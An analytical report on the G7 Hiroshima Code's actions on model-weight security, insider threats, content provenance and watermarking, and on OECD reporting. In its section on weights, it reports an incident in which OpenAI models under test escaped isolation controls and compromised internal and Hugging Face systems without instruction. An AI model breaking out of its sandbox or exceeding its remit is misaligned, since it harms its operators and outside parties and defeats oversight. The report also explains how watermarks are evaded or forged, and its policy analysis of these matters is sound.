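# Security, Content Provenance, Research and Standards in the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct

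## What the Code asks and how companies report on it

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code) lists eleven voluntary actions for organizations that build the most capable AI. The G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. It published the Code on 30 October 2023, along with a less detailed set of Guiding Principles. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued the same day, the leaders called on developers to commit to the Code and promised to review and update both documents as necessary.

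The Code addresses organizations that develop "advanced AI systems", a term covering the most advanced foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and generative systems. The G7 set no threshold of computing power or capability, so an organization largely decides for itself whether the Code applies to it. Universities, charities and public agencies may endorse the Code too. Organizations should follow it "in line with a risk-based approach", which means with effort proportionate to the risk, and each organization judges what is proportionate. There is no penalty for ignoring the Code. The G7 presented it as guidance to follow while governments worked on more lasting and detailed rules.

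The G7 also called the Code a living document, but the text seems not to have changed since 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that collects companies' reports on the Code, still linked to the original file in *Inside AI risk management*, a post of 23 November 2026. The questionnaire that companies fill in has been revised instead.

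In short form, the Code calls on organizations to:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and deployment.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish what their systems can and cannot do, and the uses that suit them.
4. Share information and report incidents to industry, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Write, apply and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
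6. Invest in security, including physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Build ways for users to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Prioritize research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritize AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, notably climate, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.
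11. Manage the data that goes into their systems and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first five actions are about finding risks and telling people about them. Actions 6 to 11 are more varied, and the G7 was firmer about some than others.

### How firm the wording is

Every action has a heading in the imperative, so the differences only appear in the text underneath.

| Action | Main verb | What the verb applies to | Qualifiers |
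|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Security | "should" | Keeping model weights in a secure environment with limited access | "appropriately secure"; suited to "the relevant circumstances" |
| 7. Content marking | "should"; "encouraged" for labels and disclaimers | Naming the service or model in provenance data; tools for checking content | "where technically feasible"; "endeavor to" |
| 8. Safety research | "commit"; "encouraged" for sharing results | Conducting and funding research; investing in mitigation tools | None on the commitment, but no amount either |
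| 9. Global challenges | "should" | Supporting digital literacy; working with civil society | None, and no amount |
| 10. Standards | "encouraged" | Contributing to technical standards and using them | "where appropriate" |
| 11. Data and intellectual property | "encouraged"; "should" for obeying the law | Data quality, privacy and copyright safeguards | "appropriate" |

Action 8 uses the firmest verb for one of the vaguest duties. Organizations "commit" to research on safety, security and trustworthiness, but the G7 did not specify an amount, a share of the budget or a test of what counts. A company with a small safety team and a few publications has arguably met the commitment. It is also unclear who has made it, since a company that never endorsed the Code has not committed to anything. Action 9 is similarly vague and uses a weaker verb, so a single literacy program and a partnership with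 a charity would largely meet it.

Action 7, by contrast, lets companies judge whether marking content is feasible, but its guidance on provenance data (information about where content came from) is about as specific as any in the Code. Because it applies "where technically feasible," a company can conclude that its text output, for example, cannot carry a reliable watermark (a signal in the content itself that software can detect) and leave that text unmarked. If the company does attach provenance data, the data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user.

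Under Action 6, each company judges what "appropriately secure" means for its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can use them to run the model. The G7 did not specify a security level or the class of attacker the defenses should withstand. It did list some measures that a company either has or lacks: a process for managing vulnerabilities, regular security reviews, and a program for detecting insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who might steal, leak or sabotage what they work on.

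The word "encouraged" leaves companies almost entirely free to decide what to do. A company that never sends anyone to a standards body has not broken Action 10, and one with weak copyright safeguards has not clearly broken Action 11. Action 11 uses "should" only for complying with applicable legal frameworks, which companies were already required to do.

### The reporting framework

The G7 promised in the Code to develop monitoring tools. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes what followed. G7 ministers took up the promise in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, and the OECD ran a pilot that summer. In February 2025, the OECD launched the reporting framework, a public questionnaire on how an organization applies the Code.

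An organization may report if its home jurisdiction belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues point out that, at the start of 2026, this rule excluded companies from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

The company answers every question and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* put the time needed to answer the questions at three to four hours. Under OECD rules, the Secretariat then checks that the jurisdiction is eligible, that no question is blank and that the links work, but it does not assess the substance. The OECD publishes the report in full, and the company is supposed to file again within 12 months.

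The OECD may delist a company that lets its report lapse or acts inconsistently with what it reported. It can also request supporting information that stays private. But since the Secretariat does not assess the substance of reports, evidence that one is false would probably have to come from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

Version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 mostly open questions under seven themes:

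- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- organizational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

The themes of the OECD's questionnaire do not match the Code's actions exactly. Content authentication had two of the 39 questions, while research and global interests had four each. Technical standards had no theme of their own and came up under five others. Some questions could be answered in one word. On insider threats, for example, the OECD asked only whether the organization had a detection program.

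The OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026. Respondents first tick their role: model developer, application developer (a firm that builds products on top of models) or deployer (one that puts them to use). Each block of questions is labelled with the roles it suits. Many questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. For example, in version 1 the OECD asked when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all, and how", while version 2.0 has a list of fifteen measures to tick, from cutting the test environment off from outside networks to keeping audit logs. A company can still skip the list and describe its approach in general terms under "other". The new version also has questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy.

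### Who has reported

The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks* (September 2025), covered 20 reports, and the total for 2025 reached 25. Organizations filed another 31 under version 2.0 between June and September 2026, and the OECD published four more in November, none from a large developer. Much of the growth came from French organizations, which filed no reports in 2025 but nine of the 31 in 2026. France held the G7 presidency that year, and the OECD launched the new version in Paris.

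Coverage of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, has barely changed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere filed in 2026. Google published its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025 and probably filed again in 2026, since an unnamed United States entry dated 2 October 2026 fits it. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so by the end of November 2026 it had missed the annual deadline. There are no reports from Mistral AI, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer in either year.

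Pledges have been a poor guide to which organizations file reports. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organizations that had promised a report, including Amazon and Mistral AI. Only about twenty had filed by the end of November. Anthropic filed although it was not on the list. Some of the missing reports may still come, because the OECD accepts them at any time and will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

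### What a reader can learn from the reports

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, gathered 110 survey responses, and interviewed civil society representatives, practitioners at large developers and deployers, and people who had helped design the framework. The survey deserves less weight than the reading of the reports because the team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent any wider population. Researchers were the largest group of respondents. Brookings also takes unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had filed reports, and one author has since moved to Amazon Web Services, though the findings are not very favorable to the donors.

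The study found that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their governance without separating what they already do from what they plan or are trying out. They reported red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would let a reader judge whether it works. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions took the form "does your organization do X?", which a company could answer without describing X.

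The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organizations wrote about company-wide practice, ten combined that with details about particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. The appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists report lengths from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, with Anthropic at 10 and OpenAI at 30. Length is a crude measure, because some companies replaced answers with links to their own policy documents, which they can later edit or take down. More troubling, the study found that foundation model developers under heavy public scrutiny, with the capacity to give more detail, may give less and point readers to documents they manage themselves.

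Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organizations to report and described the results in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published on the OECD's blog. Many companies had been unsure how much to disclose, or whether to write as a developer or a deployer. But the broad definition of an advanced AI system had also let in firms that work with small or open-weight language models, which stricter rules might have kept out. Several companies valued the internal work of preparing a report, such as getting departments to agree on terms and responsibilities, as much as the published report.

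Ranking met more resistance. When the researchers showed a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly that scores would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part and turn disclosure into a performance. Organizations that might receive a low score have an obvious reason to object, but the worry about participation is serious because the scheme is voluntary and a company that dislikes its rank can stop filing. Salesforce, which reported in both years, argued in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that public reports on a single platform move companies from "trust me" to "show me". That seems too generous while the OECD does not check the substance of the reports. Customers can usefully compare what two companies wrote, but they still have to trust that both reports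 are accurate.

Version 2.0 addresses the complaint about comparability better than the one about verification. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a mix of structured and open questions with guidance for different roles, and the new questionnaire has both. The structured questions make answers much easier to count. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 reporting organizations build or deploy AI agents and that 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. However, these counts are based on what companies report about themselves, and ticking a box takes even less effort than writing a vague paragraph.

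Much of the reporting will be familiar to companies that operate in Europe. In June 2026 the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those align with them strongly or partly, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company that already complies with the EU rules can therefore reuse much of its evidence. Filing mainly adds publicity, since the OECD publishes every report in full.

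## Protecting model weights and guarding against insiders

In Action 6, the G7 called on organizations to assess their cybersecurity risks, keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, manage vulnerabilities, review their security regularly and run an insider threat detection program. That program should be as strong as the protection an organization gives its most valuable trade secrets. Model weights have their own sentence, which uses "should", while algorithms, servers and datasets appear only among the things that security controls "may include".

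Much of the wording came from a voluntary commitment on model weights that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. The G7 kept the passage on insiders almost word for word, along with the phrase "appropriately secure environment" and the aim of preventing "unsanctioned release". It added a risk assessment, a process for managing vulnerabilities, regular reviews, physical security and the aim of reducing unauthorized access.

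The companies had told the White House that they would limit access to people whose job requires it, which an auditor could check against a staff list. The G7 called more loosely for "limited access". Its sentence on storage also covers the weights of advanced AI systems in general, rather than just the unreleased weights in the White House commitment, which makes it an odd fit for a model that anyone can download.

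### Why weights, and what the controls do

Training a frontier model takes months on a large computing cluster, but the result is a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The developer cannot recall the copy, patch it or cut off the people who misuse it, and the thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

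A developer cannot simply lock the files away. The servers that answer customers need the weights in memory, often in several data centers, and researchers need them for experiments. So the controls mostly make the files harder to reach and make attempts easier to notice:

- **Access limits** reduce the number of people whose password or laptop is worth stealing. Some developers add two-party control, under which a second person has to approve any access to the weights, so a thief needs an accomplice or a second account.
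- **Separated environments** keep the weights on machines with no direct route to the office network or the internet. An attacker who gets into an employee's email then still has to break into another system. The developer can also cap how fast data leaves. At one megabit per second, copying that terabyte would take about three months.
- **Logging** records who opened which files and when. It does not stop a theft, but it can reveal one in progress, provided that someone reads the logs and the people under observation cannot edit them.
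- **Physical security** matters because someone standing in the data center could remove a drive or attach a device and avoid the network controls altogether. Many developers rent their computing, so the guards and locks belong to another company.

Insiders are harder to deal with because they already have legitimate access. A detection program looks for unusual behavior, such as an engineer downloading files unrelated to their current project. Without vulnerability management and regular reviews, the other defenses become less effective as attackers learn and as the company adds servers, suppliers and staff.

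### Which attackers?

The G7 did not specify which attackers companies should defend against, so a company could call its weights "appropriately secure" if its defenses would stop a disgruntled contractor but do almost nothing against a foreign intelligence service.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed a scale that fills this gap. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand, and gave each attacker a rough size and budget.

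| Level | Attacker the system would probably stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
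| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also listed measures for each level, so a company can compare its defenses with them. But rating a system on the scale means predicting whether it would stop an attacker such as a state agency, and the company may never find out that the prediction was wrong, because a successful thief has no reason to announce the theft. The budgets are also out of date. AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, so ten experts can probably do more now than RAND assumed in 2024.

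The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Each company that signs it sets its own security goal, which names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. Signatories also accept that "appropriate" measures will often mean at least the state of the art, a much stricter standard than the G7 attached to the same word. For unreleased weights, the chapter lists specific measures, such as keeping a register of every device and location that holds a copy. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for these models, so a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

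### Anthropic's standard and the dispute over it

Anthropic put its ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) into effect in May 2025 with the release of the model Claude Opus 4. The standard was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, and it specified in unusual detail which attackers it was meant to guard against. These were hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, most insiders, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover state programs that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

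The first argument was over the exclusions for insiders. Anthropic had already excluded insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that the standard was in force, it also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request more access. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before claiming to meet it. The timing does look bad. Engineers who work with the weights every day are very difficult to stop, which is a reason to exclude them, but they are also the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND included disgruntled employees in its third group of attackers without a similar exception.

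In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting even the revised standard. Anthropic runs its models in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka said senior people at those companies could arrange physical access to the machines and extract the weights. Because the companies also compete with Anthropic, he argued, such a group would be a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had committed to withstand. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied briefly that the May change had dealt with the concern. Habryka understood this to mean that Anthropic counts staff at its cloud providers as insiders, and the senior ones as sophisticated insiders, an interpretation he considered strained.

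Anthropic's position is at least consistent, and a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would lose a lot of business. But few readers would guess that "corporate espionage teams" excludes the companies with the easiest access. Outsiders could not determine whether the defenses would hold, because only Anthropic and its suppliers have the evidence. They could only argue about the text, which was possible because Anthropic had specified which attackers it meant to defend against. Action 6 is less specific about attackers, so a similar argument about it is hard to imagine.

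Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the Transparency Hub on its website, last updated in July 2026, capability and usage thresholds determine which security measures the company requires. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, subject to independent external review. The policy is still voluntary, but Anthropic's protection of weights now also falls under its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which it uses to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Breaking a promise about weights could therefore have legal consequences in California, but would have none under the Code.

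### From the Code to a company's answer

The G7's sentence on weights became part of question 2(g) in version 1 of the reporting framework. The OECD split the question into five parts: how the organization assesses cybersecurity risks, how it protects weights and other valuable assets, how it manages vulnerabilities, how often it reviews its security, and whether it has an insider threat detection program.

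Anthropic (2025) answered all five parts with a single sentence directing readers to two sections of its Transparency Hub, one of which was called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". By July 2026 the equivalent section was called "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and the page contained the following.

| Part of question 2(g) | Relevant content on Anthropic's page, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessing cybersecurity risks | Threat modeling and independent assessors |
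| Protecting weights | Two-party controls, access validation for each user, multifactor authentication |
| Managing vulnerabilities | A disclosure policy with a reporting form, and rewards for people who find flaws |
| Frequency of reviews | "Regular" reviews of threat models, with no interval |
| Insider threat detection program | No mention |

The entry on weights is the most useful because it names a specific measure, two-party control, that a company either has or lacks. Anthropic had the same sentence on the page in August 2025. However, the entry appears under a heading about external testing, where a reader looking for the protection of weights could easily miss it. The main cybersecurity section begins with two items that don't protect Anthropic's own weights, a program that vets security professionals who want to use Claude for restricted work and a product that scans customers'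 code.

The OECD asked a yes-or-no question about whether Anthropic has an insider program, and the page the company cited in reply no longer contains an answer. Anthropic may still have such a program, since its 2025 standard covered most insiders, which would be difficult without some way of detecting them.

Other organizations named more practices in their reports. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, widely used practices included zero-trust architecture (checking every request for access, even from inside the network), penetration testing (hiring attackers to try to break in), and real-time monitoring. Naming these practices is more informative than providing a link, but they are common at large companies in any industry, and a reader can't tell from the names whether they protect the weights or only other systems, such as payroll.

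In version 2.0, the OECD replaced question 2(g) with checklists and a required description of the main security measures. For valuable AI assets, a company can tick secure storage of weights, role-based access, access logs, specialized hardware for sensitive computation, and confidentiality agreements. For insiders, the OECD replaced the single yes-or-no question with options for pre-employment screening, monitoring for suspicious activity, staff training, and escalation procedures. A company can also tick that it has delegated these responsibilities by contract to a model or infrastructure provider. That disclosure is helpful given the dispute about Anthropic's cloud providers.

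The change also lost some detail. In version 1 the OECD asked how often a company reviews its security measures, while in version 2.0 a company can tick that it does so "regularly". A separate question covers how often it reviews its risk management as a whole. There is also no box for two-party control and no question about which attackers the defenses should stop. The ticked boxes can show which kinds of control a developer reports having, but a developer at RAND's second level and one at its fourth could tick the same boxes.

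Companies have a reasonable defense for being brief, since a detailed public account of which behavior triggers an alarm would help the people the alarm is meant to catch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that developers send indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. That seems right for alarm thresholds and system diagrams, but it is a weak excuse for leaving out whether an insider program exists or how often reviews happen.

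Outside auditors could examine the rest without publishing it. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a White House plan that centers on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plan includes three companies, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, that have never filed a report under the Code through the OECD's process. It too is voluntary, and its value for Action 6 will depend on whether the auditors are allowed to test how the companies protect their weights.

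### What protecting weights leaves open

"Unsanctioned release" means release against the developer's wishes, so Action 6 does not restrict a developer from publishing its weights on purpose. A company that keeps its weights private should have secure storage, access limits and an insider program, but a company that posts an equally capable model for download no longer has secret weights to protect. Publication and theft create much the same risk of misuse, because in both cases strangers have copies that nobody can take back.

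The G7 had reasons not to discourage the publication of model weights. Open weights let small firms and public institutions adapt a model to their own needs, and France's 2026 G7 presidency requested an OECD discussion paper on the economic benefits of openness, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. The United States has taken a similar approach. Its review of models before release will reportedly cover only closed ones, according to Digital Journal's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). The EU's code of practice addresses published weights explicitly. Its security measures for a model end once the provider publishes the weights, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. Protecting the weights in either case would achieve little, because anyone could download them or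 those of a more capable model. In the G7's text, the danger of publishing a capable model falls under the general duty in Action 1 to evaluate risks before deployment.

Distillation gets around the controls without touching the weights. A competitor sends a model a very large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This may require only ordinary customer accounts, so two-party control and locked server rooms do not prevent it. In September 2026, US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is less complete than theft, because the copy picks up only the abilities that show in the answers. The defenses are limits on use, checks on who is behind an account, and software that spots suspicious patterns of prompts. Action 6's general call for cybersecurity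 suited to the risks might cover these, and Action 2 covers monitoring for misuse after release, but neither mentions copying through outputs.

The last gap is that AI agents can also act as insiders. The G7 wrote the insider passage in 2023 with staff in mind, but companies now give agents accounts, tools and access to internal systems. The OECD found that 16 of the 26 reporting organizations that build or deploy agents describe how their risk management covers agents across a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the full setup, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, rather than the model alone. Size does not seem to explain the difference, since one of the firms that assess what each tool could do without human action has fewer than ten employees.

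An incident at OpenAI shows that a company's own AI models can pose an insider threat, as employees can. During internal cybersecurity tests run with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

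Some of the usual defenses against insiders, such as access limits, logging and monitoring, also apply to agents, but background checks, confidentiality agreements and staff training do not. Under the EU's code of practice, protection against insiders includes preventing models from copying themselves out of the developer's systems or sabotaging its work. The OECD instead covers agents in a separate question, with checkboxes for restricting their tools, requiring human approval, monitoring them and logging their actions. These measures are sensible, but neither that list nor the one on insiders has a checkbox for whether a company's agents can access its model weights.

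## Marking AI-generated content and setting technical standards

In Action 7, the G7 called on organizations to help people recognize AI-generated content. Under that heading, it listed several things to do:

- Attach provenance data that names the service or model.
- Try to build a tool with which users can check whether the company's system made something.
- Collaborate on research into these techniques and invest in it.
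- Use labels or disclaimers so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

Action 10, on technical standards, is closely related. It covers watermarking, testing, cybersecurity and public reporting, and the G7 singled out interoperable standards for telling AI content from other content. Interoperability matters because a mark is of little use to the public if only the company that made it can read it.

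Much of Action 7, like much of Action 6, comes from the White House commitments of July 2023. Those commitments required marking only for audio and visual content, and excluded material that nobody would mistake for reality. The G7 wrote "content", which includes text. This was a big extension, because text can't carry a mark as well as images and sound can.

### Signed records and what happens when they disappear

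For files, the leading technique is C2PA, an open standard named after the industry coalition that maintains it. Users see the result as "Content Credentials". When an image generator makes a picture, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The generator writes a record of which tool made the picture and how.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string that changes if anyone alters the image, and puts it in the record.
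3. It signs the record with a private key that only the company holds, and attaches the record to the file along with a certificate identifying the company.
4. Later, a checker recomputes the hash, tests the signature against the certificate, and looks up whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

The check fails if someone has changed the picture or the record since signing. A successful check shows who signed the record. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that it does not show that the content is true.

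The record is easy to lose. A platform may strip it on upload, and taking a screenshot or changing the file format also removes it. The check then finds no record, just as it would for a picture that never had one, so a missing record is not evidence that a person made the picture. Action 7 is addressed to developers, so it does not cover platforms that remove the records.

The usual remedy is to add an invisible watermark to the image. The generator makes tiny changes to the pixels in a pattern that software can detect. An image has so many pixels that the pattern can often survive a screenshot or resizing. If the watermark contains an identifier, a checker can use it to fetch a stored copy of the lost record. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising way to get reliable results. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the researchers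 are frank about the standard's limits. They found, for instance, that records from an ordinary offline camera can't support high confidence unless the hardware itself protects the signing process.

The same study describes "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could use an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky, and the tool would accurately record that AI had processed the image. A platform that reduced this record to an "AI" label would mislead its users, even though nobody had forged anything. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of an image changed, which would help only people who look past the label.

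Provenance systems have also drawn a human rights objection. WITNESS, an organization that helps people film abuses, has warned for years that these systems could expose the person behind a recording. A time, place or device can identify someone even if the record contains no name. The G7 partly addressed this by saying that provenance data "need not include user information", but this still allows companies to include it. The wording also doesn't help people who remove the provenance data for their own safety and then find that viewers trust their footage less. The concern is greater for camera footage than for AI-generated images, and Action 7 covers only the latter.

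### Why text is harder

C2PA works for text only inside files that can hold a record, such as PDFs. The record is lost when someone pastes a paragraph into an email, so a mark that stays with copied text has to be in the choice of words.

A language model usually has several acceptable candidates for the next word and picks among them partly at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2023 that makes use of this choice. Before each word, software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green word. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words.

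Take a passage of 200 words. With no watermark, about 100 would be green by chance, and the standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. Suppose the detector counts 130 green words. The excess, measured in standard deviations, is

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Unmarked text would score that high only about once in 90,000 passages, so the watermark is a much better explanation than luck.

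If someone replaces half the words, the 100 surviving words contain about 65 green ones and the 100 new words about 50, for a total of 115. The z-score then falls to (115 − 100) / √50 ≈ 2.1. About one in 60 unmarked passages scores that high. An operator that flags only passages above 4 will nearly always miss the edited text. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch it slightly more than half the time, but a university that checked 10,000 essays written entirely by students would then wrongly flag about 230 of them.

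Length matters just as much. An unedited 50-word passage marked at the same strength also scores only 2.1, while an 800-word passage could lose half its words and still score 4.2.

Editing weakens real watermarks more than this example suggests, because changing one word also changes the lists for the words that follow. If each word's list depends on the two words before it, replacing a quarter of the words at random leaves about 42% of the choices readable (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

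OpenAI's own tests show that editing can sharply reduce watermark detection. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that the company's detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens, with a target of one false alarm per hundred unmarked passages. The same article reported that detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words changed. Swapping just 10% of the words for synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*.

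Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It uses the key and a few preceding words to settle word choices that would otherwise be random, rather than favoring a green list. Detection still depends on having enough free choices. Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the mark is sparser in factual passages and in most code, where often only one word will do. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human text, it may change too little for the mark to be detectable. But a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original. A detected mark is therefore evidence that Claude processed the text, but not necessarily that Claude wrote it.

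People can also forge watermarks. Hamamoto cites research by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, who approximated a secret watermarking rule for under $50 by querying a model through its public interface. Someone with that approximation could put a company's watermark on text that its model never produced. And anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can switch the watermark off.

### What companies have done

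Early reports under the Code showed much disclosure but little marking. The OECD found in its 2025 analysis of the first 20 reports that most organizations told people about AI through user policies and product design. Larger firms were piloting watermarks and signed records, but adoption was limited. Organizations had therefore done more of the labeling and disclaimers that the G7 only "encouraged" than of the marking it said they "should" do. However, some of the 20 were small firms or advisory bodies with no large model of their own to watermark.

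The big developers had not marked much text either. In a comparison from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found text watermarks at Google but none at Anthropic, Meta or xAI. OpenAI had developed a method but not released it, partly because it feared stigmatizing people who use AI to write in a second language. The institute also answered "yes" on text watermarks for the Chinese developers, but it based this on a national standard for visible labels, which are different from a hidden statistical signal.

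A year later the picture had changed a good deal.

| Developer | Text marking, November 2025 | Text marking, late 2026 | Access to the text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID on most AI-generated text | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers (as of 2025) |
| Anthropic | None found | Watermarks on current Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organizations, such as regulators, media and fact-checkers |
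| OpenAI | Developed but not in use | Default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

The entry for Google in late 2026 comes from Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, and the entry for Anthropic comes from its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic's mark may fail on six older models when a customer changes the settings that control randomness. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had published no error rates for its detector by mid-August. Without them, a teacher or an editor can't tell how much weight to give a positive result.

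For images, OpenAI now does most of what the G7 intended. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that OpenAI's images would carry a SynthID watermark as well as the C2PA records the company had used since 2024. OpenAI also opened a public tool for checking whether an image came from its systems, and extended it to audio in July. OpenAI rightly treats the result as inconclusive when the tool finds no signal.

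None of the three companies lets ordinary users check text, even though the G7 wanted tools for "users". OpenAI's stated reason is the risk of missed marks and false alarms. There is also a security argument for restricting access. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which an attacker keeps changing the content and rechecking it with a public detector until the mark no longer registers. They recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before anyone opens a detector to the public. The G7 did not address the trade-off between letting everyone check content and making the marks harder to defeat.

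### From a clause to a standard

"Reliable content authentication" is too vague for an outsider to test, but a technical standard such as C2PA's can make it testable. The C2PA specification sets out what a record contains and how to sign it, so anyone with a checker can see whether a file complies. C2PA also runs a conformance program with a public registry of products that meet the specification, which OpenAI joined in 2026. Since version 2.3, the program has also defined security levels for signing certificates, so a platform can distinguish a record signed in a well-protected system from one signed on an insecure device. The coalition has also proposed its specification as an ISO standard, which would bring it closer to the international standards the G7 described in Action 10.

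Text watermarks have nothing comparable. Each company has its own key, so a reader with an anonymous essay would have to ask every provider in turn, and each check would add to the risk of a false alarm. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given human text is almost 10%. A study for the European Commission (2026) included interoperability in its criteria for judging text-marking techniques, meaning how feasible detection is across providers and technologies. Action 10 could do the most good by advancing this kind of detection, on which companies have made the least progress.

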